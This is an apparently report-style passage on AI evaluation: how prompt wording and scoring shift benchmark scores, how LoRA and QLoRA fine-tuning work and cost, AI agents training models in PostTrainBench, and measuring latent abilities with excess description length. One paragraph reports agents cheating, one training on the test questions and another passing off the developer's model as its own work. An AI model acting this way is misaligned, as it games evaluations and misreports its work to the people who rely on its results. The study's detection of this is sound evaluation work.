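Some prompts really are better than others, and their advantage lasts. Suppose that the ten prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points and the standard error is still 3. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 5 points, since 4² + 3² = 5², and the best of the ten will be about 7.7 points above the average. On average, 16/25 of this lead, or 4.9 points, is real, and the other 2.8 points are luck. On a second test with new questions, the same prompt would lead by about 4.9 points. The best reachable score should include only the real part of the lead, because someone who used the prompt later would not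 benefit from the luck.

### Tests of newer models

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared four public software libraries that test models on GPQA Diamond. The libraries used four different prompts and set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to values from 0 to 1. When the group varied these settings for gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%.

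This six-point range is weak evidence that the prompt matters. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score of 77% has a standard error of about 3 points. The differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw a similar range when it repeated the test with one fixed setup. Epoch AI found bigger problems with the companies that host open-weight models. Some hosts returned errors or cut responses short. One failed to apply the requested reasoning level, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

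*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) shows how a small test can make the choice of prompt seem to matter more than it does. Ku gave eight reasoning models questions from the American law school admission test with three prompts: the bare question, detailed instructions to reason like an expert, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. On a 77-question test, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with the three prompts, in that order. On 1,037 other questions it scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%, so the gap between its best and worst prompts fell from 17 points to 1.5. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% on the larger set, but scores so close to the maximum leave little room for a prompt to help.

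The order of examples still has some effect. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5, and 14 open models with up to 27 billion weights. The average standard deviation in scores was 2.0 points when they reordered a fixed set of examples and 2.3 when they changed the examples. These variations are much smaller than the swings of 2021, but they can still reverse the ranking of two models with close scores. Li and colleagues could find a nearly optimal order by trying up to 128 orders on separate labeled questions, but the best order for one set of mathematics problems was only average on another.

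Damaged prompts cause larger losses. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typing errors, stray characters and paraphrases to six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each group of changes, they took the one that lowered the score most, then averaged these losses. Word-level damage such as typing errors lowered GPT-5's score by 9.3 points and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.5 points, while paraphrasing lowered them by 5.7 and 0.4 points. Selecting the worst result exaggerates the loss. The researchers also ran each condition only once, so their figures include ordinary variation between runs, and they tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

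Romanou and colleagues found that a single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of their comparisons. That figure includes swaps between models that were almost tied, so it overstates how often a buyer would choose a different model.

Few-shot examples can also change a ranking. *IndoNutriQA* (Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight language models on Indonesian questions about patients' nutrition reports. The models answered 137 questions with no examples and again with five. The researchers scored the responses by their word overlap (F1) with answers that nutritionists had written.

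| Model | F1 with no examples (rank) | F1 with five examples (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 42.6 (1) | 54.3 (2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8 (2) | 55.6 (1) |
| GPT-4o | 37.5 (3) | 50.3 (3) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.1 (4) | 43.1 (5) |
| Merak-7B | 32.4 (5) | 41.8 (7) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 (6) | 42.6 (6) |
| BioMistral-7B | 29.8 (7) | 40.1 (8) |
| Sahabat-AI-8B | 26.8 (8) | 43.3 (4) |

Every model improved, by between 7.0 and 17.7 points. Sahabat-AI, a model tuned for Indonesian, rose from last place to fourth. The change at the top is less certain because the five-example scores of the first three models are statistically tied. Fatyanosa and colleagues suggest that the examples mainly taught the models the style of the reference answers. If so, the zero-shot ranking partly reflected which models already wrote in that style. These are older models, so the result is weak evidence of the size of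 the effect in today's leading ones.

Two tests of more recent models found that wording had a large effect on scores for open-ended work. *AlienBench* (2026) scores how structurally novel a model's description of an alien organism is. Across six wordings of the request, Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.8 to 6.6, and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.1 to 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher under four of the wordings and GPT-6 Astra under the other two. But there were only about ten responses per wording, and the overall ranking was mostly the same across wordings.

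The other test, *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (2026), has models use software tools to answer geographical and environmental questions. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that comes before a user's request. Replacing it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 25.8% to 48.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 30.1% to 41.9%. Both increases were larger than any gap between neighbouring models in the benchmark's ranking. They come from single runs, but Haiku's 22.6-point increase is hard to explain by chance alone.

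### Does the sensitivity come from rigid scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. One common method compares the probabilities of the listed options without letting the model write a response. Another searches the response for an expected string, so it can mark a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it differently. With either method, a new prompt can lower the score without making the model worse at the task.

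One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. It compared rigid scoring methods with a language model that judged whether each response meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when answers were scored by the probability the model gave each option. The standard deviation was 28 points with this method and 0.5 points with the judge. For the four open models, using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings from different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

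A judge was not necessary on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, where the rule-based scorer could recognise equivalent expressions and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

This is a convincing explanation of the instability on ARC-Challenge. It also casts doubt on some of the early figures, since Sclar and colleagues mainly used option probabilities. They found even larger differences when they matched the beginning of a written answer, but that method is rigid too. However, the comparison changes both how answers are scored and what the model has to do. With option probabilities, the model only ranks the choices, while the judge reads an answer the model has written. Part of the improvement may come from letting the model respond in its usual way.

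The argument is weaker for harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation between rankings of the four open models was only 0.50 even with the judge. Human annotators also checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. The verdict was the same under all 12 templates for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. An average score can hide changes in verdict, because answers that become right can cancel out answers that become wrong.

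In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (August 2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned open-weight models to reason in Greek and found both scoring errors and real effects of the answer format. All 12 fine-tuned versions they compared did worse than the original on commonsense questions, with a deficit of 3.0 points. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions again and requested only a letter, the fine-tuned versions did better than the original by 1.7 points, so the researchers withdrew their claim that the training had made the models forget something.

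Those differences amount to about nine and five answers out of 300, so their exact size is uncertain. Letter-only answers didn't work on every task either. On logic questions with three options, they reduced the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

One of their scoring programs wrongly took the last option mentioned in a response as the answer, so a model that answered correctly and then explained why the other options were wrong got no credit. On one test this gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points. A similar problem may affect the results for agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 30.1% on *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* but 85% when the scorer gave partial credit, and the developers provisionally attributed the gap to the format of its tool calls. Some of the gains from the new system prompt could therefore come from better formatting.

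Scores can also depend on which language model acts as the judge and how its instructions are worded, though the effect is often small. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark about physical risks, used two other judge models to rescore the same responses from five models, including Claude Opus 5.5. No score moved by more than 1.5 points, although one judge reordered three models that were within 1.9 points of each other. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports a similar pattern when only the wording of the judge's instructions changes. Across 12 wordings, the safest and least safe of six models kept their places, while those in the middle often swapped.

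Better scoring can't remove the effect of a prompt that changes what the model does. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave six open models the same problems in five wordings and measured how much the accuracy gap between two models changed with the wording. On problems about networks, reading the answer from a marked line instead of from the probability of the first letter cut the median change from 25 points to 5. On problems about molecules and music, the scoring method made almost no difference.

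They then let the models call software tools. On molecules, the gap between two models moved by a median of 17 points, compared with 2 points when the prompt already contained the tool's output. The wording affected whether some models used the tool. Asked to count the heavy atoms in one molecule, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B called the counting tool under four wordings and was right each time. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it counted the atoms itself and got the answer wrong.

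## How does cheap fine-tuning work, and what does it cost?

A company with 1,000 labelled film reviews can put some of them in a prompt or use all of them to train the model further. After the training, the model can label a review without any examples in the prompt.

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods for this kind of training. In one of them, supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts and the responses the model should give. The model calculates a probability for each token of the desired response, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise that probability. The loss, or error, on a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. For example, if the desired response to a hostile review is "negative" and the model gives that token a probability of 60%, the loss is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. When training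 raises the probability to 90%, the loss falls to 0.11.

Preference fine-tuning uses judgements about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning, the trainer supplies problems and a way to score the answers. The model writes several responses to each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose one of four attempts at a sum is correct and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. If all four attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

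### What LoRA trains

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. This takes a lot of memory because, along with each weight, the training software usually stores a gradient, which shows how to change the weight, and two running averages based on past gradients. LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

Most of a language model's weights belong to large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix W with

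W′ = W + γBA

where W stays frozen and training changes only B and A. If W has n rows and n columns, B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the rank, and γ is a constant that sets the scale of the addition.

Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix trains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, LoRA's matrices B and A each contain 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so LoRA trains 131,072, or 0.78% as many.

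This saving limits which matrices BA can be. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so every row of BA is a multiple of A. For example, a column (1, 2) and a row (3, 4) give the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). At rank 16, BA is the sum of 16 such matrices, while full fine-tuning can change each number in W independently. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), LoRA rests on the hypothesis that a low-rank matrix can capture the changes a model needs in fine-tuning.

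Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before.

The trained matrices form an adapter. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, a rank-16 adapter on every matrix contains about 44 million numbers. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up roughly 88 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model. A server can keep one copy of the model and many adapters in memory and use different adapters for different customers at the same time, with each adapter creating a separate configuration.

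QLoRA reduces memory further by storing the frozen weights at lower precision, typically 4 bits each instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest available value and converts it back to a more precise format for calculations. The adapter stays at higher precision because training changes it in small steps.

The next table gives approximate memory for a model with 8 billion weights, based on four bytes for each gradient, running average and adapter number.

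| Method | Frozen or original weights | Adapter and training data for each trained number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16 GB | 96 GB | 112 GB |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16 GB | 0.7 GB | 17 GB |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 4 GB | 0.7 GB | 5 GB |

Processing the training text takes additional memory in all three cases. Full fine-tuning of this model needs more than one 80-gigabyte data-centre processor, while QLoRA can still run on the graphics card of a good gaming computer.

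### Does LoRA match full fine-tuning?

The most favourable evidence for LoRA comes from Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and colleagues published in September 2025. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning, using both LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 and full fine-tuning. For each setup, they tried a range of learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, and kept the best.

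High-rank LoRA reduced the loss as quickly as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters did too at first, but after a point that depended on the rank, their loss fell more slowly. Schulman and colleagues concluded that these adapters had run out of capacity for what the data contained.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* gives a very rough rule that LoRA works well if it trains at least as many numbers as there are tokens in the training responses. A rank-32 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 88 million numbers, enough by this rule for 88,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, found a similar limit when it trained models to write up medical consultations. At 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning, while rank 8 and above still matched it.

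Where the adapters go also affects performance. Hu and colleagues recommended adding them only to the attention matrices. Each layer also has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately and holds most of the weights. In Thinking Machines' experiments, adapters on attention alone did worse than adapters on the MLPs alone, even when both had about 250 million numbers to train. LoRA's performance also fell more than full fine-tuning's when each training step averaged over a large batch of examples.

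In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Schulman and colleagues attribute this to how little information such training provides. When the only feedback on a response is a single final score of right or wrong, the model learns at most about one bit from it. One of their experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each, which supplied at most about 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 adapter had about 3 million parameters. A supervised example provides information with every token, so a long one can provide a thousand times more than a response scored only as right or wrong.

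LoRA also saves computation. For an n-by-n matrix, full fine-tuning takes about n² multiplications to process a token, n² to pass the error back to earlier layers and n² to work out how to change W. LoRA skips the last step and adds 6nr multiplications for its two small matrices:

(2n² + 6nr) / 3n²

With n = 4,096 and r = 16, this comes to 67.4%. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to repeating the experiments with the company's free training software, also gives about 67%.

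Other researchers have found that LoRA performs slightly worse than full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews several comparisons. In one, researchers trained Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, and LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at ranks 16 and 64 but matched it at rank 256. In another, from 2022, researchers found that those who had earlier reported equal performance had used the same questions to select a version of the model and to report its score. With separate questions and 10 to 20 repeated runs, LoRA scored 0.7 to 1.9 points lower on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

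Poor settings may account for some of these shortfalls. LoRA needs a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines attributes LoRA's poor reputation partly to people reusing the rate for full fine-tuning. But the company has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells only LoRA training, and its supervised experiments measured loss instead of task scores. LoRA could still score a point or two lower on a particular task without contradicting either set of results. For a tester looking for a model's best reachable score, that gap is small compared with the benefit of being able to try many more training runs.

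*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that the two methods can reach similar scores through different changes to the weights. One study reviewed in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports that capturing 90% of the variation in a full fine-tuning update takes 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* cites evidence that LoRA keeps a model's predictions closer to those of the original, while full fine-tuning fits the training data more closely. Two versions of a model with the same score on the target task may therefore differ in other ways, including how they respond to harmful requests, so a tester can't assume that results for one hold for the other.

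### What a small job costs

Thinking Machines' training service, Tinker, charges by the token. Suppose a company trains a model three times over on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, for 15 million tokens in all. At the November 2026 prices in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, the job would cost the following.

| Model | Total weights | Price per million training tokens | Price of the job |
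|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | $0.44 | $6.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | $0.737 | $11.06 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | $4.103 | $61.55 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | $32.00 | $480.00 |

GPT-OSS-120B costs less than the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B because it uses only about 5 billion of its weights for any one token.

Renting a processor can be cheaper still. Huynh (2026) estimates in *Tinker Model Pricing* that a processor rented for $1.30 an hour can train an adapter for an 8-billion-weight model on 14 million tokens an hour. At that rate, the Qwen3-8B job would cost about $1.40. Huynh's employer rents out processors, and the estimate assumes that the user has working code and keeps the processor busy. Failed runs add to the cost. In a tutorial Huynh mentions, training Qwen3-8B on 7,244 examples used about $25 of credit, including failed runs.

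Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to generate the responses it is trained on. With 10,000 problems, 32 responses to each and an assumed 1,000 tokens per response, Qwen3-8B would generate 320 million tokens. Tinker charges $0.60 per million tokens for generation and $0.44 per million for training, so the run would cost about $333.

The examples can easily cost more than the training. If an expert needs five minutes to write each one and earns $40 an hour, 1,000 examples cost about $3,300. Someone who can download a suitable dataset, or have another model write one, avoids most of that expense. A $1,000 adaptation budget would then pay for the Qwen3-8B job about 150 times, so a tester with that budget can't reasonably cite cost as a reason to skip fine-tuning when the weights are public.

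### Who can still fine-tune in 2026

OpenAI is withdrawing the service that let customers fine-tune its models themselves. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the service lost access on May 7, 2026. Those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on July 2. The remaining customers won't be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. The notice doesn't give a reason.

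Customers can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models, which it has begun to do. The company set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o4-mini. Customers could train o4-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning for $100 per hour of training, according to OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*.

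Open-weight models remain widely available for training. Tinker opened to all customers in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the Chinese model families Qwen, GLM and Kimi. These services also drop models, as Tinker did with its Llama models in June 2026, but anyone who has the weights can still train them on other hardware.

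OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning leaves ordinary customers mainly with prompts, tools and scaffolds for adapting its models. OpenAI, or anyone who stole the weights, could still train the models further.

Although small fine-tuning jobs are cheap, Lambert argues that the complete post-training done by leading developers is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it requires. It typically involves many rounds of training across a wide range of tasks, whereas the jobs priced here adapt a model to a single task.

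### AI agents that do the training

Fine-tuning also takes skill, and its cost is the hardest part of an adaptation budget to estimate. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could supply that skill. Each agent received a small pretrained model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a data-centre processor. The agents started with no training code or data and had to choose their own methods. They could not train on the test questions or submit a different model. The study paired four models, each with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, with seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations.

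In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. Before training, Gemma scored 0% on a check of 20 questions. Claude found a public dataset, wrote code for LoRA training and removed examples that resembled the test. Its first attempt used 203,178 examples and ran out of time after almost six hours. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples, and Gemma scored 28.7% on the test. After Claude trained again on 30,000 examples, Gemma scored 37.3%. The run cost $4.62 in fees for Claude and at most about $30 for the processor.

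The benchmark's overall score is a weighted average across tasks, with more weight on those where the developers' own post-training had gained less.

| Configuration of the four small models | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained only, standard prompts | 7.5% |
| Pretrained only, few-shot prompts | 18.1% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| Trained by GLM-5.2 with TrainExplorer | 39.0% |
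| Post-trained by their developers | 51.1% |

The last two agent results come from *TrainExplorer* (November 2026). TrainExplorer is a scaffold that directs an agent to choose from methods in more than 300 papers and to change one part of the training at a time. The same GLM-5.2 model scored 31.7% with an ordinary coding scaffold, so an agent's skill at training models also depends on its scaffold. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models, so these scores probably understate what agents can now do.

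Agents have trained models that outscore the developers' own versions on single tasks. On BFCL, which tests whether a model can write correct calls to software functions, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. The agent trained the model only for that test, whereas Google had built a general assistant. A high score on one benchmark is weak evidence that the model is good overall, but it matters for misuse, because someone with a harmful purpose may need only one ability.

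The agents train models reliably but choose conservative methods. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) analyzed 1,338 runs and found that agents completed the process from preparing data to submitting a model and improved on the pretrained models on every benchmark. The PostTrainBench website reports that all of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA on nearly every task and Kimi K2.5 used QLoRA in more than half its runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used full fine-tuning about two-thirds of the time.

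Some agents cheated. MiniMax M2.5 trained on the full set of test questions, repeated ten times. Kimi K2.5 failed several times to train a model, then submitted the developer's finished model as its own work. Rank and colleagues used a language model to look for such cases and replaced the cheating agents' scores with those of the model before fine-tuning. A tester who has an agent do the fine-tuning needs a similar check.

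### Fine-tuning and prompting on the same models

Comparisons of fine-tuning with few-shot prompting have often tested the two methods on different models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the method from that of the model. For example, few-shot GPT-3 narrowly beat a fine-tuned BERT-Large on SuperGLUE, but GPT-3 was far larger. Researchers widely believed that fine-tuned models did worse on inputs unlike their training data because the models learned accidental patterns in that data.

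*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared fine-tuning with prompting, using the same number of examples and the same models, which ranged from 125 million to 30 billion weights. It found that fine-tuned models can generalise well to unfamiliar kinds of input, so testers have no general reason to expect prompting to give more robust results.

Fine-tuning can also be cheaper over time, as *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) argues. A model has to process the examples in a prompt with every question, but fine-tuning is done only once. Suppose a prompt contains 50 examples of 500 tokens each. At Tinker's prices, processing them with Qwen3-8B costs about half a cent per question, or a tenth of a cent if the software stores and reuses the calculation. Training the same model on 1,000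 such examples three times costs $0.66. Fine-tuning becomes cheaper after about 135 questions, or about 680 with reuse. The saving is larger with an expensive model, if its owner allows fine-tuning. At the rates in OpenAI's *Pricing*, those 50 examples add 25 cents to each question for GPT-6 Astra, or 2.5 cents with reuse.

PostTrainBench is a newer comparison of fine-tuning and few-shot prompting on identical models, though the AI agents that did the fine-tuning could use far more data and computation than a few-shot prompt does. Models fine-tuned by Claude Opus 4.6 scored an average of 5.1 points higher than the same models did with few-shot prompting, but this lead came entirely from function calling. Few-shot prompting did better on school mathematics (45.0% to 41.0%) and programming (31.5% to 24.7%), so a mediocre training run can be worse than a few examples.

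GPT-5.6 Sol's training beat few-shot prompting on all seven benchmarks, with scores of 69.5% on school mathematics and 64.0% on programming. The difference was greatest on function calling, where the pretrained models averaged 1.5% without examples in the prompt, 1.7% with them, and 94.4% after at most ten hours of training on one processor.

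## Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach one?

GPT-5.6 Sol's training greatly improved the small models' function calling, but the scores don't show how much the models had already learned in pretraining. The models may have known how to write function calls and needed to learn only the required format, or the training may have taught them something new.

Fine-tuning can elicit an ability the model already has or teach it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a latent ability can get the same score before training as a model that lacks the ability. They argue that the difference matters for safety, because eliciting a latent ability may take so little data and computing power that someone with few resources could do it. Teaching a new ability takes more information, and the amount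 is easier to predict.

Suppose two models each score 10% on a set of chemistry problems. Twenty solved problems raise model A's score to 60%, while model B needs 50,000 to reach the same score. A tester who asks the questions without giving solved examples will report the same result for both. But for a user who can supply only twenty examples, the elicitation gap is 50 points for model A and close to zero for model B.

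### How much information does adaptation add?

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on only 1,000 examples, and the resulting model, LIMA, followed instructions well. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with people.

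Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, attribute much of the later argument over the hypothesis to its vague terms. Critics, including Lambert, took it to mean that a few examples should bring a model close to its best score. The critics found that scores on many tasks kept rising with much more training, and concluded that the hypothesis was incomplete.

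To make the question measurable, Vergara-Browne and colleagues asked how short a program could be and still reach a given score, given the model's weights. The program could contain a prompt, training examples or a LoRA adapter, all of which counted towards its length. With a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, Olmo 3 32B scored 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without adaptation, none of the three pretrained models in the study scored above 29.6%.

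Pretraining was essential to these results. The researchers' best score with the smaller Olmo 3 7B was 67.6% when they started from the pretrained weights and 1.1% when they started from random ones. But the pretrained model needed about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) to reach its best score, and another model, SmolLM3, needed about 6 gigabytes. A few hundred bytes may be enough for a fair score, but the best score may require far more, so whether an ability counts as latent depends partly on the score a tester has in mind.

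After the developers' own post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little further difference, perhaps partly because the developers had included training data for these benchmarks.

Even a short program can take a lot of data and computing power to find. The measure counts only the length of the finished program and leaves out these resources, which are part of an adaptation budget. The measured length is also only an upper bound, because someone may later find a shorter program.

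### Training a handful of numbers

Another way to limit how much fine-tuning can add is to train very few of the model's parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between the pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. For k trained parameters, the share of the gap recovered is

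R(k) = (score with k parameters − pretrained score) / (fully fine-tuned score − pretrained score)

At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 200 bytes. That is far too little to hold the knowledge needed to answer a broad set of questions, so most of that knowledge must already have been in the model's frozen weights.

An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. One such curve, with the number of parameters k on a logarithmic scale, is R(k) = 1 / (1 + (50/k)^0.64). Its constants are invented so that 50 parameters recover half the gap and 5,000 recover 95%.

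| Parameters trained (invented curve) | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 5 | 19% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 500 | 81% |
| 5,000 | 95% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

Each row has ten times as many trained parameters as the one before. The gain is largest in the middle of the curve and small at the end, so gaining the last few points of performance takes far more trained parameters than closing the first half of the gap.

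"Up to 50%" describes the best result, so on another task 100 parameters may have recovered only 5% of the gap. The percentage also doesn't show how large the gap was. Half of a gap between 10% and 70% is 30 points, but half of a gap between 80% and 84% is only two. If full fine-tuning worked poorly, a small improvement would look like a large recovery.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to adapt Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by training only 13 numbers. Together they take up 26 bytes, and each controls the strength of a fixed pattern of changes to the model's weight matrices. This raised the model's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a model learning from written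 solutions also has to absorb their irrelevant details.

Some of that 15-point gain may come from the test format. In a second set of experiments, which took its baseline from earlier work, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. The gains on harder problems are more convincing. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% after full fine-tuning.

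Morris and colleagues propose that the model already had the necessary knowledge and needed to change only its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data contained similar problems. If so, part of the latent ability may be memory of those problems. All the experiments were on mathematics, so they don't show that 26 bytes would bring out an ability in biology or programming.

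### Measuring what a model learns from its data

A small number of trained parameters limits what a model can learn, but it doesn't measure how much the model did learn. For that, Donoway and colleagues define excess description length (EDL):

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first training example just before the model learns from it, ℓ₂ is the loss on the second, and so on. L is the final model's average loss on test examples. With natural logarithms, the losses are measured in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

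In one hypothetical case, a model's losses on five examples are 3.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 nats, and its final test loss is 0.5. The EDL is 2.5 + 0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 2.6 nats, almost all of it from the first example. In a second hypothetical case, the loss also starts at 3.0 and ends at 0.5, but it falls slowly over 1,000 examples and averages 1 nat above its final value. The EDL is then 1,000 nats, about 385 times as much. Comparing losses before and after training would show the same improvement in both cases.

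The name comes from data compression. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the labels of a dataset, and both have the inputs and identical copies of a model. The better the model predicts a label, the fewer bits Alice needs to send it. After each label, both train their copies on it in the same way, so Bob ends up with Alice's trained model even though she never sends him its weights. EDL is the length of Alice's message minus the length she would need to send the same number of new labels using the final model throughout.

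Donoway and colleagues use simplified models of learning to explain how EDL behaves. If the labels are random, no training can improve predictions on new examples. With two equally likely labels, a sensible model's loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, before and after training, so the EDL is zero on average. Memorising the training labels would not lower the test loss. A clearly positive EDL therefore indicates that the data contained something the model could generalise from.

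Learning a format can look like learning an ability. Suppose the training responses all begin with "The answer is", while the model normally gives only a number. Its loss on those three words starts high and falls after a few examples, even if it can't solve the problems. EDL per example may fall while the model learns the format and rise later as it learns the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the loss only on the answer itself.

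The later rise can occur when a task has many parts. If a task depends on 100 separate facts and each example shows one at random, a model needs about 519 examples on average to see them all. Until then it can't predict well on the whole task, and examples can become more useful as it nears full coverage. With elicitation, the first few examples have most of the effect, and EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows.

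An ability that helps on few inputs has little effect on EDL. Learning a rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of inputs improves the average prediction by only 0.01 bits. A broad test could therefore hide a dangerous skill, so a tester looking for one should measure EDL on questions about that skill.

The theory assumes that the training and test examples come independently from the same distribution, and that, on average, each training step does not make predictions on new data worse. EDL can be negative if training goes on too long and the model starts to memorise. It also depends on the training method, so comparisons between models should keep the method fixed. The definition covers only supervised fine-tuning.

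A low EDL alone does not show that an ability was latent. If training fails and the loss stays at 3.0, the EDL is zero and the model has learned nothing. The sign of elicitation is a low EDL together with a large improvement.

### Does prior knowledge cause the difference?

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to several model families and to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. It reports that reaching comparable performance takes orders of magnitude less information when fine-tuning elicits an ability than when it teaches one. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large share of a model's best performance. EDL also helped predict when LoRA would do worse than full fine-tuning.

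These patterns alone would not show that prior knowledge makes the difference, because the tasks that took few bits might simply have been easier. *Bits That Count* includes controlled experiments that link the patterns causally to what the model already knew. Donoway and colleagues describe one such experiment from a companion study, in which researchers taught a model multiplication, then fine-tuned it on a task that required multiplication. Learning multiplication first reduced the information needed for the second task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the EDL pattern changed from that of teaching to that of elicitation. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

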